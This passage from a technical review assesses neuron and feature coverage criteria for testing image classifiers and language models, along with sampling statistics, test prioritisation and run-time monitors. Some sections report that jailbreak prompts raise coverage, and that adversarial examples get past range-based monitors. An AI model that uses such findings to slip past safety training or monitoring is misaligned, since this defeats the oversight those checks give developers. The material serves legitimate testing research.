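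The review shows that adding tests can lower NLC. In its example, one neuron has activations of +10 and −10 on two tests, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5, although the suite still contains both original tests.

Updating the score only when it rises prevents the fall but makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the fuzzer ignores +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added.

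Kim and colleagues measured this effect on the networks from the NLC study. They shuffled each test set 20 times and compared the highest and lowest scores:

| Network | Largest drop, CIFAR-10 | Largest drop, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

A 10% drop would matter to a team checking whether new tests had improved the score. It matters less for the diversity experiment, where the ordinary ImageNet pictures scored at least 14 times as high as the noisy copies.

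NLC also has no maximum. The NLC team chose not to set one because nobody can eliminate all of a network's mistakes. They advise developers to push the score as high as they can, which leaves no clear point at which to stop. The scale differs widely between networks. The CIFAR-10 test pictures raised NLC by 0.61 on MobileNet-V2, 1.03 on ResNet50 and 403.95 on VGG16, so the number means little on its own.

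Adding up the absolute covariances also loses information about how the neurons vary together. The review gives two covariance matrices for three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third, and each pair has a covariance of 1. In the other, only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC gives them the same value.

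Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over. The determinant is 56 for one matrix and 48 for the other. They acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and can still fall when tests are added. It is also zero if any neuron's output never changes, or if the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons.

Finally, NLC adds up the scores of all the layers, but some layers have much larger outputs than others. In every case that Kim and colleagues checked, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. A classifier's last layer outputs a score for each class, so NLC mostly measures how much these class scores vary. That may be why it detects varied pictures so well, but the rest of the network has very little effect on the total. The review recommends reporting each layer separately.

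### Which suite ought to score higher?

Nobody knows the true coverage of a test suite, so the NLC team decided in advance which suites should score higher and checked which criteria ranked them that way. Kim and colleagues think this order was wrong in places, which would undermine the comparison with other criteria.

They object most strongly to the rule that adversarial suites should score higher than ordinary ones. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug covers less code than a full suite that triggers none. Similarly, a suite of only adversarial examples may reveal many failures and still leave most normal behaviour untested. The objection is reasonable because finding failures and covering the network's behaviour are different goals. NLC's high scores for PGD examples therefore don't show that it measures coverage well, although they could still be useful to someone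 looking for failures.

The review also disputes whether the harmless set of altered pictures should score below the ordinary test set. Adversarial noise moves a picture closer to the boundary between classes even if the answer stays the same, and such pictures may reveal errors that appear after retraining. To test this, Kim and colleagues used mutants, which are versions of a neural network with deliberate defects that imitate common developer mistakes. A test set "kills" a mutant if it shows a difference between the mutant and the original. Of 101 mutants, the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set killed 44 and the altered set killed 46.

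A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered set is better, but it casts doubt on the claim that the altered set must be worse. The review describes altering the test set, whereas the NLC team altered only 1,000 of the set's 10,000 pictures. If Kim and colleagues altered all 10,000, their result doesn't test the smaller set that the NLC team ranked below the ordinary pictures.

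Their argument about variety is weaker. They compared histograms of neuron activations and found that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen pictures had nearly the same average histogram as the full test set, while noisy copies of 100 pictures from a single cluster had a very different one. But an average histogram can show that a small sample is representative, not that it contains every unusual case. A poll of 100 people can match a country's average age without including anyone over 95. A tester looking for rare failures is still better off with 10,000 different photographs than with copies of 100.

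To avoid such arguments, the review proposes building a series of test suites, each containing the previous one plus more tests, so that later suites are at least as strong by construction. Researchers can then measure how well a criterion responds as the suites grow and find more mutants or real faults. The review notes that nobody has yet built a comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks.

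### Scores with a limit and scores without one

The dispute over NLC leaves designers of new criteria with a choice between discrete and continuous scores. A criterion that divides activations into slices or buckets has a finite list of requirements. Its score can't fall as tests are added, doesn't depend on their order, and reaches 100% when they meet every requirement. But it treats activations in the same slice as identical, and someone has to choose the slice width. A continuous score keeps the differences between activations and may need no settings, but it has no obvious point at which testing is complete.

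| Score | Can new tests lower it? | Does order matter? | Maximum | What the tester chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC | no | no | 100% | number of slices |
| Surprise coverage | no | no | 100% | layer, upper bound, number of buckets |
| MCC | no | no | 100% | compressing model, number of sections |
| NLC, formula only | yes | no | none | nothing |
| NLC, updated only when it rises | no | yes | none | nothing |

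A continuous score can have a maximum. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, measure how closely a neuron's activations match an even spread over its range:

coverage = −KL(even spread, the neuron's activations)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the score can't exceed 0. Adding many similar tests makes the activations less even, so the score can fall.

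Because this score changes smoothly, the researchers could seek coverage during training as well as testing. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in four ways and attacked each with PGD:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% |
| Ordinary, also seeking coverage | 28% |
| On PGD examples | 71% |
| On PGD examples that also sought coverage | 34% |

Seeking coverage helped ordinary training a little, but it cut the benefit of adversarial training by more than half. Piat and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage isn't a relevant metric for measuring or improving robustness.

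A continuous score can also be monotonic and independent of order. One example, for a single neuron, is the difference between its highest and lowest activation. Tests at +10 and −10 give a score of 20, and adding tests at +5 and −5 in any order leaves it at 20. This score needs no settings, but it isn't affected by activations between the extremes, so it loses the information about dense and sparse regions that NLC is meant to keep. Kim and colleagues suggest that volume-based measures might extend the idea to many neurons, though they expect them to be hard to compute. For a layer of 500 neurons, the volume would be 500-dimensional, and any suite with 500 tests or fewer would score zero.

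## Do these criteria work on language models?

Almost every experiment so far used networks that classify images or steer cars. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, predicts what comes next in a piece of text. It processes the text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers combine information from different tokens and feed-forward layers then transform each token separately. Researchers have to adapt the criteria to measure coverage on such a model.

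### What changes when the input is text

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, prompts of 100 tokens. Text also has no equivalent of the small range of pixel values around a picture, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. A tester therefore can't assume that similar texts should get the same answer.

In a language model, a neuron produces one activation for each token, so coverage needs a rule for combining them. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over all the input tokens. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the last token of the prompt, whose activations can depend on all the earlier tokens. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) follows the answer as the model generates it, and one of its criteria counts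 a neuron as covered if its activation passes the threshold at any step. If a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.2, the last is 0 and the highest is 0.9, so at a threshold of 0.5 only the any-step rule counts the neuron as covered.

Language models have too many neurons for the criteria that need the most computation. Sign-sign coverage compares every pair of tests, and 5,000 texts make about 12.5 million pairs, so Ren and colleagues left it out. They also left out path coverage and combinatorial coverage, because the number of requirements grows too fast.

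Researchers disagree about KMNC, NBC and SNAC, which need each neuron's range on the training data. Zhou and colleagues rejected all three as too slow. In their experiment, the hidden states (the activations that one layer passes to the next) for 8,000 prompts, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data, took up 5.2 terabytes. A tester would only have to store the minimum and maximum for each neuron, but would still have to run the model on its entire training text.

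Ren and colleagues kept the three criteria and described their choice of how much data to use as a subjective trade-off between stability and the resources required. In their classification tests, ordinary texts that the models classified correctly scored 45% to 50% on NBC, compared with 2.8% for ordinary photographs on VGG-19. Setting the activation ranges from too few texts would explain this, because the ranges would be too narrow and ordinary activations would often fall outside them.

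Free-text answers are also harder to check than class labels, because many different answers can be right. For translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues use the drop in BLEU, a score for how many words and phrases the output shares with a reference text. A good translation that uses other words gets a low score. Xie and colleagues use other language models as judges, one for truthfulness and one for toxic content, so some of the failures they count may be mistakes by the judges.

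### Do errors raise coverage, or only new texts?

Ren and colleagues ran the broadest study. They list six models but give detailed results only for BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). They tested seven criteria in 11 settings, which makes 33 cases across the three models. The criteria were neuron coverage (NC) at three thresholds, KMNC with three numbers of slices, NBC, SNAC, NLC, a version of NLC that counts a test only if it raises the score (NLC+), and causal coverage. The six tasks were translation, summarisation and four classification tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

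These models are small by current standards. Modern language models have up to hundreds of billions of parameters (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *RACC*), and Llama-2 dates from 2023. The criteria did about equally well on all three models, and Ren and colleagues argue from this that size makes little difference. But the three models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the criteria would do on a model fifty times larger than Llama-2.

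The first experiment has the control group that DeepGauge lacked. It started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, and the researchers made two altered copies of each. One copy had a small change that left the model's answer the same, such as "How" misspelled as "Htow". The other had a similar change that made the model answer wrongly, such as "medicine" misspelled as "medicwne". The researchers then added each set of copies to the original texts and measured the rise in coverage. The table gives the increases in percentage points for decoder-only models, the family that includes Llama-2.

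| Criterion | Rise with harmless copies | Rise with misclassified copies |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Nearly all of the rise in coverage came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. Ren and colleagues report total rises across all their cases of 2.757 for the harmless copies and 2.849 for the misclassified ones, so harmless changes produced 97% as much new coverage. The average difference per case is tiny whether taken from their abstract (0.32%), their results section (0.28%) or the average of the figures in their summary table (about 0.23 percentage points).

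Results varied around the average. For decoder-only models, misclassified copies raised NC at a threshold of 0.75 about twice as much as harmless copies did. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 cases, so some criteria respond slightly to errors. A tester couldn't make much use of this, because a 22-point rise in NBC could come from a thousand failures or from none.

Zhou and colleagues tested four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters on ordinary questions, paraphrases of them, harmful requests that a safety-trained model should refuse, and jailbreak prompts written to get around that training. In the later layers of Llama-2, the activations for ordinary questions, refused requests and jailbreak prompts fell into separate groups. Coverage under most criteria rose more when the researchers added jailbreak prompts than when they added paraphrases.

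But manipulated prompts also tend to look odd, with unusual templates and instructions, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Coverage rose for these prompts even on the two models that had no safety training to get around. The study did not include harmless prompts in the same formats as a control, so the higher coverage could come from the format alone, much as it came from the misspellings in the other study.

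Some criteria failed a simpler check. Adding 500 paraphrases to a set of 1,500 questions should hardly change coverage, but it raised the number of top-k patterns (TKNP) in the attention layers by about 33%, because almost every prompt produces its own pattern. Neuron coverage (NC) rose by only 3%.

### Telling a varied suite from a repetitive one

Coverage does better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues repeated the NLC team's test with text, comparing 5,000 different texts with two suites of slightly altered copies of a small sample, one as large as the original suite and one larger. As with pictures, the different texts should score highest and the smaller suite of copies lowest.

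By the researchers' count, the order was right in 26 of the 33 classification cases. One of the 26 is an error, because on T5, NLC+ scored the different texts at 0.479, below the 0.481 it gave the larger suite of copies. On translation and summarisation, the order was right in 18 of 22 cases.

NBC, SNAC and causal coverage ranked the test suites correctly every time, while NLC and NLC+ did so in only four of ten cases by the researchers' count. This is almost the reverse of the image experiments, where only NLC ranked the suites correctly. NLC's weakness fits the objection that its score can fall when tests are added. The success of the older criteria is harder to explain. Ren and colleagues don't say how large their larger suite of copies was. The larger suite in the image study was ten times the size of the original, and a smaller multiple would have made the test easier to pass.

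A second experiment varied the mix of classes. The researchers compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. Part of this result is automatic, since adding texts to a suite can't lower any of these scores except NLC's. The comparison between the two larger suites is more useful because they are the same size. Two of the three exceptions were ties on BERT, where NC was already at 99.9% or more for both suites. The other was NLC+ on Llama-2, where 2,500 texts scored slightly higher than 5,000 from the same class.

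Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with nine criteria designed for transformers. Four of these summarise each attention head's output by its mean, variance or shape and divide the range of that number into slices. Three count neurons that are highly active at one or more steps of the answer. The last two measure how much of the model's range of uncertainty the tests cover. To make each suite of 1,000, they randomly altered 100 questions covering one, two, three or all categories of a question-answering benchmark. On all three models, coverage was highest on every criterion for the suite with all the categories. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, for example, top-k coverage rose from 18.8% with one category to 32.1% with all of them.

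A tester who already knows the categories can count them. Ren and colleagues suggest that the scores could help someone choose which texts to label from a large unlabelled collection. However, the suites in these experiments differ greatly. Most real choices are between more similar suites, and coverage gave little guidance in those cases on images.

### Using coverage to find failing texts

Ren and colleagues also built a text fuzzer that uses the same kind of queue as DeepHunter. It starts with 1,000 seed texts and alters them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. Each run produced 10,000 texts, and for the classification tasks they counted how many the model misclassified.

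| Guide | Texts that fooled the model, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| NC, NBC and SNAC together | 2,045 |

NC alone added 15 failures, an increase of 0.15 percentage points that could easily be chance. The three criteria together added 456, raising the share of failures by 4.56 points, from 15.89% to 20.45%. The paper's introduction gives a gain of 3.35%, which doesn't match its results. On translation and summarisation, random changes lowered the BLEU score by 7.11%, single criteria by 7.56% to 7.94%, and the three combined by 10.65%.

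This result favours coverage more than most of the image studies did, but the comparison isn't quite fair. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the random run altered the original texts, while the guided runs could alter a text repeatedly. Texts with more changes will fool a model more often, and some may no longer deserve their original label. The guided run with all three criteria also took about 265 seconds on classification, and the paper gives no time for the random run. At its success rate, random mutation would need about 2,900 more texts to find another 456 failures. If it could produce them in the time that measuring coverage takes, it would do as well.

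The *LeCov* experiments included a better control, a run that decided at random whether to keep each new prompt. Xie and colleagues report that testing guided by their criteria triggered failures more often than several rival methods. However, judge models determined what counted as a failure, so a prompt that confused the judge would also count as triggering one.

### When features share neurons

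Neuron coverage assumes that each neuron stands for one learned rule, but in language models one neuron often contributes to many features. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) presents evidence that a language model's activations are sparse linear combinations of features. Each feature adds its own pattern of activation across a layer, and only a few features are present at a time, so a layer can represent more features than it has neurons.

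For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three features. French text adds (1, 0) to the neurons' activations, computer code adds (0, 1) and medical text adds (0.7, 0.7). The model can still tell the features apart if they rarely occur together, since French and code at once would give (1, 1), which looks like a strong medical signal. At a threshold of 0.5, one medical text in English activates both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100% even if the test suite contains no French or code. An activated neuron therefore shows only that the tests included at least one of the features it contributes to.

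One response is to measure directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, in place of single neurons. Wei and colleagues do this for safety tests. They run 100 harmful requests through the model, average the results from several middle layers, and use a standard statistical method to find the 64 directions along which the activations for these requests vary most. Each new prompt x then gets a score for each direction j:

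score(x, j) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the prompt's activations, μ is the average for the 100 requests, and vⱼ is the direction. Six criteria work much like the older ones. For example, one counts the directions that at least one test activates above a threshold, and another counts the pairs of directions that at least one test activates together.

The researchers added harmless prompts to a suite of harmful ones. These should not raise coverage in a test of how a model handles harmful requests. On two sets of prompts, coverage rose by an average of 0.76% and 2.68% under the researchers' own criteria, and by 21.56% and 43.26% under five neuron-level criteria. When a suite of fixed size covered ten categories of harm instead of two, coverage rose by about half under their criteria and hardly changed under the neuron-level ones. In another experiment, their scores ranked prompts that got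 around the model's safety training higher than the neuron-level scores did. The researchers ran these experiments on three 7-billion-parameter models and also checked the scores on a 13-billion-parameter model.

The score depends on which 100 requests the tester starts with. When the test suite and the starting set had no categories of harm in common, the average score fell by 25%. A tester who left a category out of the starting set might therefore have no direction for it, and could reach a high score without testing it. In the queue experiment, Wei and colleagues took the starting requests from the same benchmark as the prompts they ranked, which probably helped their criteria.

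### Coverage of learned features

A sparse autoencoder finds features without a starting set of harmful requests. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few of them for each input. With such a list, the natural criterion is:

Feature coverage = (features that at least one test activates) ÷ (number of features)

In the two-neuron example, the single medical text would score 1/3 instead of 100%. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses a version of this measure, limited to features relevant to a task, to decide what training data to generate. It also proves that grouping activations into clusters only approximates feature coverage. But the proof assumes the autoencoder's features are the true ones, so it doesn't show that they match what the model has learned.

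A criterion based on a list of features may also include requirements that no input can meet. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), a large set of prompts activated more than 99% of the features of several autoencoders trained on the first layer, but a smaller share in deeper layers. Some of the remaining features may be rare, and others may be dead, meaning that nothing activates them. As with inactive neurons, a tester can't easily tell which. The paper excludes any feature that fewer than 20 prompts activate, because so few examples can't show what the feature responds to. By that standard, activating a feature once is a weak test of it.

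The list can also be incomplete. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that an autoencoder less reliably recovers concepts that were absent or extremely rare in its training activations. If almost none of those activations came from medical text, the list might have no medical feature, and a test suite could reach 100% feature coverage without a single medical question.

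## When exhaustive checking is infeasible, what does coverage add to the other methods?

Developers who can't check every input can still measure coverage, test on randomly drawn inputs, use gradients to search for failures, or prove that the network is safe on part of the input space. Each method supports a different claim about the network.

### One network, four methods

The ten-neuron network from earlier adds up its ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and subtracts 9.5. The result, u, must stay below 0. About one random input in 3.7 billion breaks this rule.

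| Method | Result on this network | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Eleven tests give full two-way coverage, and all pass | The tests met the listed internal requirements | Whether other inputs that meet the same requirements fail |
| Random sampling | 3,000 random inputs almost certainly all pass | The failure rate is at most about 0.1% for inputs drawn the same way, at 95% confidence | Rarer failures, other kinds of input, inputs an attacker picks |
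| Gradient attack | Five steps reach a failing input | A failure exists | How common failures are, and whether any exist if the attack finds none |
| Partial proof | No input fails if all ten numbers are at most 0.94 | No failure exists in the stated region | Everything outside the region |

The gradient attack is the quickest. Suppose it starts with every input at 0.5, so u is −4.5. Raising any input raises u by the same amount, so the attack raises all ten together. Each step of 0.1 raises u by 1, so u reaches 0.5 after five steps.

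The partial proof uses interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value each neuron can take. If every input lies between 0 and 0.94, so does every activation, their sum lies between 0 and 9.4, and u lies between −9.5 and −0.1. This one calculation proves that 54% of all possible inputs are safe. The *DeepXplore* group later used interval arithmetic to certify the robustness of real networks. Interval arithmetic can fail to prove that a safe region is safe, because it ignores how neurons depend on one another. If two neurons always output the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

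Of these methods, coverage supports the weakest claim about failures. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines a coverage metric as a function that takes a network, a set of test objectives and a test suite, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The score therefore depends on how the objectives were chosen. The survey argues for testing because verification is hard to apply to networks of industrial size, so developers instead build an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A coverage score can be part of that argument, but developers still have to explain why meeting the objectives makes a failure less likely, and the correlation studies provide little support for that explanation.

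### What 3,000 passing tests show

If a network fails on a share p of all inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 3,000 tests all pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because a higher true rate would produce 3,000 passes less than 5% of the time. With no failures in n tests, the limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

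The upper limit that passing tests place on the failure rate falls slowly as tests are added. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the failure rates that various industries accept. For equipment that people use only occasionally, the strictest of the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety levels allows one failure in 10,000 uses. Supporting that rate would take about 30,000 passing tests. For road vehicles, the accepted rate is one failure in 100 million driving hours. Supporting that by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of continuous driving.

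The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in two minutes, but they all show the same stretch of road in the same light, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 tests. And if developers retrain a network on the inputs it failed and then rerun the same 3,000 tests, a clean result may only mean that the network has learned those inputs.

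Choosing tests for their coverage also invalidates the calculation, because the chosen inputs are no longer a random sample. A tester who wants both kinds of evidence needs a separate test set for each.

Even when the assumptions hold, the limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the tests. Passing 3,000 daytime pictures limits the failure rate for daytime pictures, but not for night driving. It also doesn't limit what an attacker can do. On the ten-neuron network, 3,000 random inputs have less than one chance in a million of including a failure. The failure rate is indeed at most 0.1%, but the attack still needs only five steps to find one.

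### Why more pictures may not help

Sampling images at random is hard. Goldman and Tsotsos give 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound on the number of different photographs a camera could take at 1200 by 1200 pixels, far too many to list and sample from. People who build image datasets usually choose the classes they want and fill each one with pictures from search engines or their own cameras. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and it gives less reliable results than random sampling.

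Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from survey statistics for the error in an accuracy estimate. Leaving out a negligible term, it is:

average squared error = ρ² × (N − n)/n × σ²

Here N is the number of possible pictures, n is the number tested and σ² is the variance of the network's right and wrong answers, which is at most 1/4. The important quantity is ρ, the correlation between whether a picture is in the test set and whether the network gets it right. The formula uses the average of ρ² over possible test sets. Choosing pictures at random keeps ρ close to zero. If the people collecting the pictures tend to choose easy ones, ρ is positive. In the worst case the average squared error is σ² however many pictures they test, so the estimate could be off by 50 percentage points.

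They also work out a milder case, in which ρ is 0.1 and the test set contains half of all possible pictures. The typical error is then 5 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of 100. They conclude that for a population of 10²⁰ pictures, the test set would need 5 × 10¹⁹ pictures to match that random sample.

The last step fails because it keeps ρ at 0.1 for any size of test set, while the paper's own bound limits ρ² to at most n/(N − n) for a small sample. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore possible only if the test set contains at least about 1% of all possible pictures. For a billion pictures out of 10²⁰, ρ can't exceed about 0.000003, so the formula is no reason to think that anyone needs to test half the population.

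The broader argument still holds, and a simpler example supports it. Suppose 10% of driving happens at night, and a network gets 1% of daytime pictures and 20% of night pictures wrong. Its true error rate is 2.9%. A test set with no night pictures will give an estimate of about 1%, whether it has a thousand pictures or a billion.

Some places allow something close to random sampling. Goldman and Tsotsos suggest collecting every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. If X-rays there change little from year to year, the collection works as a random sample for that hospital. Using it for a nearby hospital also requires assuming that the two hospitals produce similar X-rays.

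Goldman and Tsotsos criticize neuron coverage (NC) because of the same concern. High coverage means the tests exercised features the network learned in training, so a test set with the same gaps as the training data can still score 100%, as in the earlier wet-road example. They add that a more accurate criterion wouldn't necessarily give better safety guarantees, because nobody can be confident that a network's activation patterns include every feature that matters in the real world.

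This objection applies to newer criteria too. Surprise adequacy measures distance from the training data, and input distribution coverage relies on compressing models trained on collected images. Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to cases where developers must show that the failure rate is below a specific figure. A biased test set can still be very useful to a tester who only wants to find some mistakes before release.

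### Choosing which inputs to label

Testers who can't check every input are usually limited by the cost of labelling. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries about nine years. Testers therefore want to start with the inputs the network is most likely to get wrong.

Coverage seems a natural way to rank them. Feng and colleagues explain why it works badly:

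- Every single input has the same top-k neuron coverage (TKNC), because it always puts exactly k neurons per layer in the top k. Almost every input also has the same k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), since it falls in one slice of each neuron's range.
- Ranking inputs by how much new coverage each one adds avoids ties at first. But with TKNC, about 1% of a test set reaches the full set's coverage, and after that there is nothing left to rank by.
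- Working out the added coverage takes time proportional to the number of neurons multiplied by the square of the number of inputs.

Their alternative, DeepGini, ignores the inside of the network. It uses only the probabilities p that the network gives to the classes:

DeepGini(x) = 1 − (sum over classes of p²)

If a two-class network assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. If it assigns 0.5 to both classes, the score is 0.5, the highest possible with two classes. The tester labels the highest-scoring inputs first, on the assumption that the network is more likely to be wrong when its probabilities are close together.

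Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with their own code. They tested DeepGini and 38 other ways of ranking inputs on digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews, using 100 separately trained networks for each task. They scored each ranking by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is high if the misclassified inputs come early:

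APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the misclassified inputs) ÷ (n × m) + 1 ÷ (2n)

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the number that the network gets wrong. With ten inputs and two mistakes, a ranking that puts the mistakes first and second scores 1 − 3/20 + 1/20 = 90%. A ranking that puts them last scores 10%, and a random order scores 50% on average.

The table gives part of their results. In the coverage rows, inputs are ranked by how much each one covers on its own, from most to least. In the second column, the ordinary test set is mixed with corrupted digits, such as blurred or noisy ones. DSA is distance-based surprise adequacy.

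| Ranking by | Digits | Digits, some corrupted | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews | Time for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 38.6% | 45.0% | 48.6% | 26.5% | 11 s |
| KMNC, k = 2 | 41.0% | 29.8% | 50.2% | 51.4% | 39 s |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | 54.0% | 44.5% | 49.2% | 60.1% | 43 s |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | 51.3% | 70.4% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 37 s |
| DSA | 92.5% | 69.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 1,060 s |
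| DeepGini | 98.2% | 87.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| 1 − highest probability | 98.2% | 88.1% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 1 s |

Most of the coverage rankings did no better than a random order. Ranking by added coverage instead changed the published scores by at most nine points. The simplest method, which subtracts the highest class probability from 1, did as well as DeepGini. On film reviews the two methods have identical scores because, with only two classes (positive and negative), they put the inputs in the same order.

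NC's APFD of 26.5% on film reviews is far below 50%, so its ranking does contain information, but it tends to put misclassified reviews late. This is likely because the network activates more neurons strongly on reviews it is sure about. Reversing the order would raise the APFD to 73.5%, matching DeepGini. But on CIFAR-10 photographs the ranking has almost no information in either direction, so a tester couldn't know beforehand which end to start from.

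SNAC's best result is 70.4% on the mixed digits, slightly above DSA's. Corrupted digits apparently push neurons beyond their training maximum, and the network often misclassifies them. The effect is smaller on clothing (59.6%) and disappears on CIFAR-10.

Weiss and Tonella used corrupted inputs because adversarial examples would have given DeepGini an unfair advantage. An attack usually changes the input just enough for a wrong class to win, which leaves the network uncertain, and DeepGini detects that uncertainty. Feng and colleagues had used adversarial examples and got more than 98%, about ten points above Weiss and Tonella's 87.8%. Coverage was also handicapped, because Weiss and Tonella cut KMNC to two slices per neuron after finding that the 1,000 or more in the original study took too long to run.

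The scoring also counts every misclassified input as a separate fault, so near-identical mistakes raise the score as much as different ones.

Uncertainty-based methods also miss some errors, because a network can be confidently wrong. The digit network that learned to read any digit with a white square as a 7 was probably sure of its answers, in which case DeepGini would rank those digits last. Adding such digits to the test suite did raise NBC. Huang and colleagues similarly object that methods using only the output layer don't show developers which internal neurons are responsible for a mistake, such as those behind a backdoor.

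Choosing inputs for retraining is a different task, since the most useful inputs are those that the training data lacked. DeepGini usually beat coverage here too, sometimes very narrowly. On film reviews with corrupted text, DSA and another version of surprise adequacy clearly did better than DeepGini.

### Where coverage still has a use

There is better evidence that coverage finds gaps in a test suite than that it finds failures. Byun and colleagues' map showed the missing 2s and 6s, and most criteria gave higher scores to suites with all the classes than to suites with only one. Coverage could also reveal a gap that nobody thought to label, such as a lack of wet roads, as long as the network responds differently to wet roads.

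How useful coverage is depends on the criterion. Kim and colleagues cite a standard software-testing definition of a coverage criterion as a rule that imposes specific test requirements. NeuraL Coverage (NLC) has no list of requirements, so a tester can't tell from a low score which tests to add. Kim and colleagues still think NLC could guide tools that generate tests, where a rising score is enough.

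Kim and colleagues also warn against equating coverage with diversity. A test suite could vary in ways that barely affect the counted neurons, and coverage is a poor guide for comparing similar suites.

Coverage may also lead a tester to inputs that gradient attacks don't produce. *DeepXplore* reports that adversarial images activated 52.3% of a system's neurons. The attacks therefore left many neurons inactive, but this doesn't show that activating them would reveal failures. Stronger evidence is that networks retrained on gradient attacks still failed on DeepHunter's images, though DeepHunter's coverage score may not be the reason.

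### Watching activations in use

Activation records can also help after a network goes into service. A run-time monitor checks each new input against what the tests covered. One version stores the activation patterns that the test inputs produced in a chosen layer. For each new input, it counts the neurons whose on/off state differs from the closest stored pattern and raises an alarm if there are too many.

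The limit has to be generous, because even two pictures of the same digit usually differ on some neurons. A monitor that required an exact match would raise an alarm for almost every picture.

A simpler version stores each neuron's lowest and highest activation and raises an alarm if any neuron goes outside its range. In a large layer, this can flag many ordinary inputs even if each neuron rarely leaves its range. For example, if each of 1,000 neurons independently leaves its range on one ordinary input in 10,000, about 10% of ordinary inputs will set off the alarm.

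False alarms also outnumber real ones when dangerous inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of dangerous inputs but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 inputs, it raises about 51 alarms, of which fewer than one, on average, is real.

Monitors can miss failures for the same reason that coverage can. In the two-neuron network, a monitor that stored the pattern from the passing input (0.5, 0.5) would accept the failing input (1, 1), which has the same pattern. CW adversarial examples, which barely raise NBC on some networks, would mostly get past a monitor based on ranges. Distance measures do better, and surprise adequacy separated adversarial examples from ordinary images well in its designers' experiments.

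Even a good monitor needs a safe response to an alarm. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that a self-driving car on a motorway can't switch off its perception just because an image looks unfamiliar. They also question how to establish the monitor's accuracy, since researchers measure it on the same kind of collected dataset whose reliability is in doubt. They accept that detecting unfamiliar inputs will reduce errors somewhat.

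*CoDANN II*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, covers run-time monitoring and the detection of unfamiliar inputs in its analysis of a system that visually detects other air traffic.

### Combining tests with proofs

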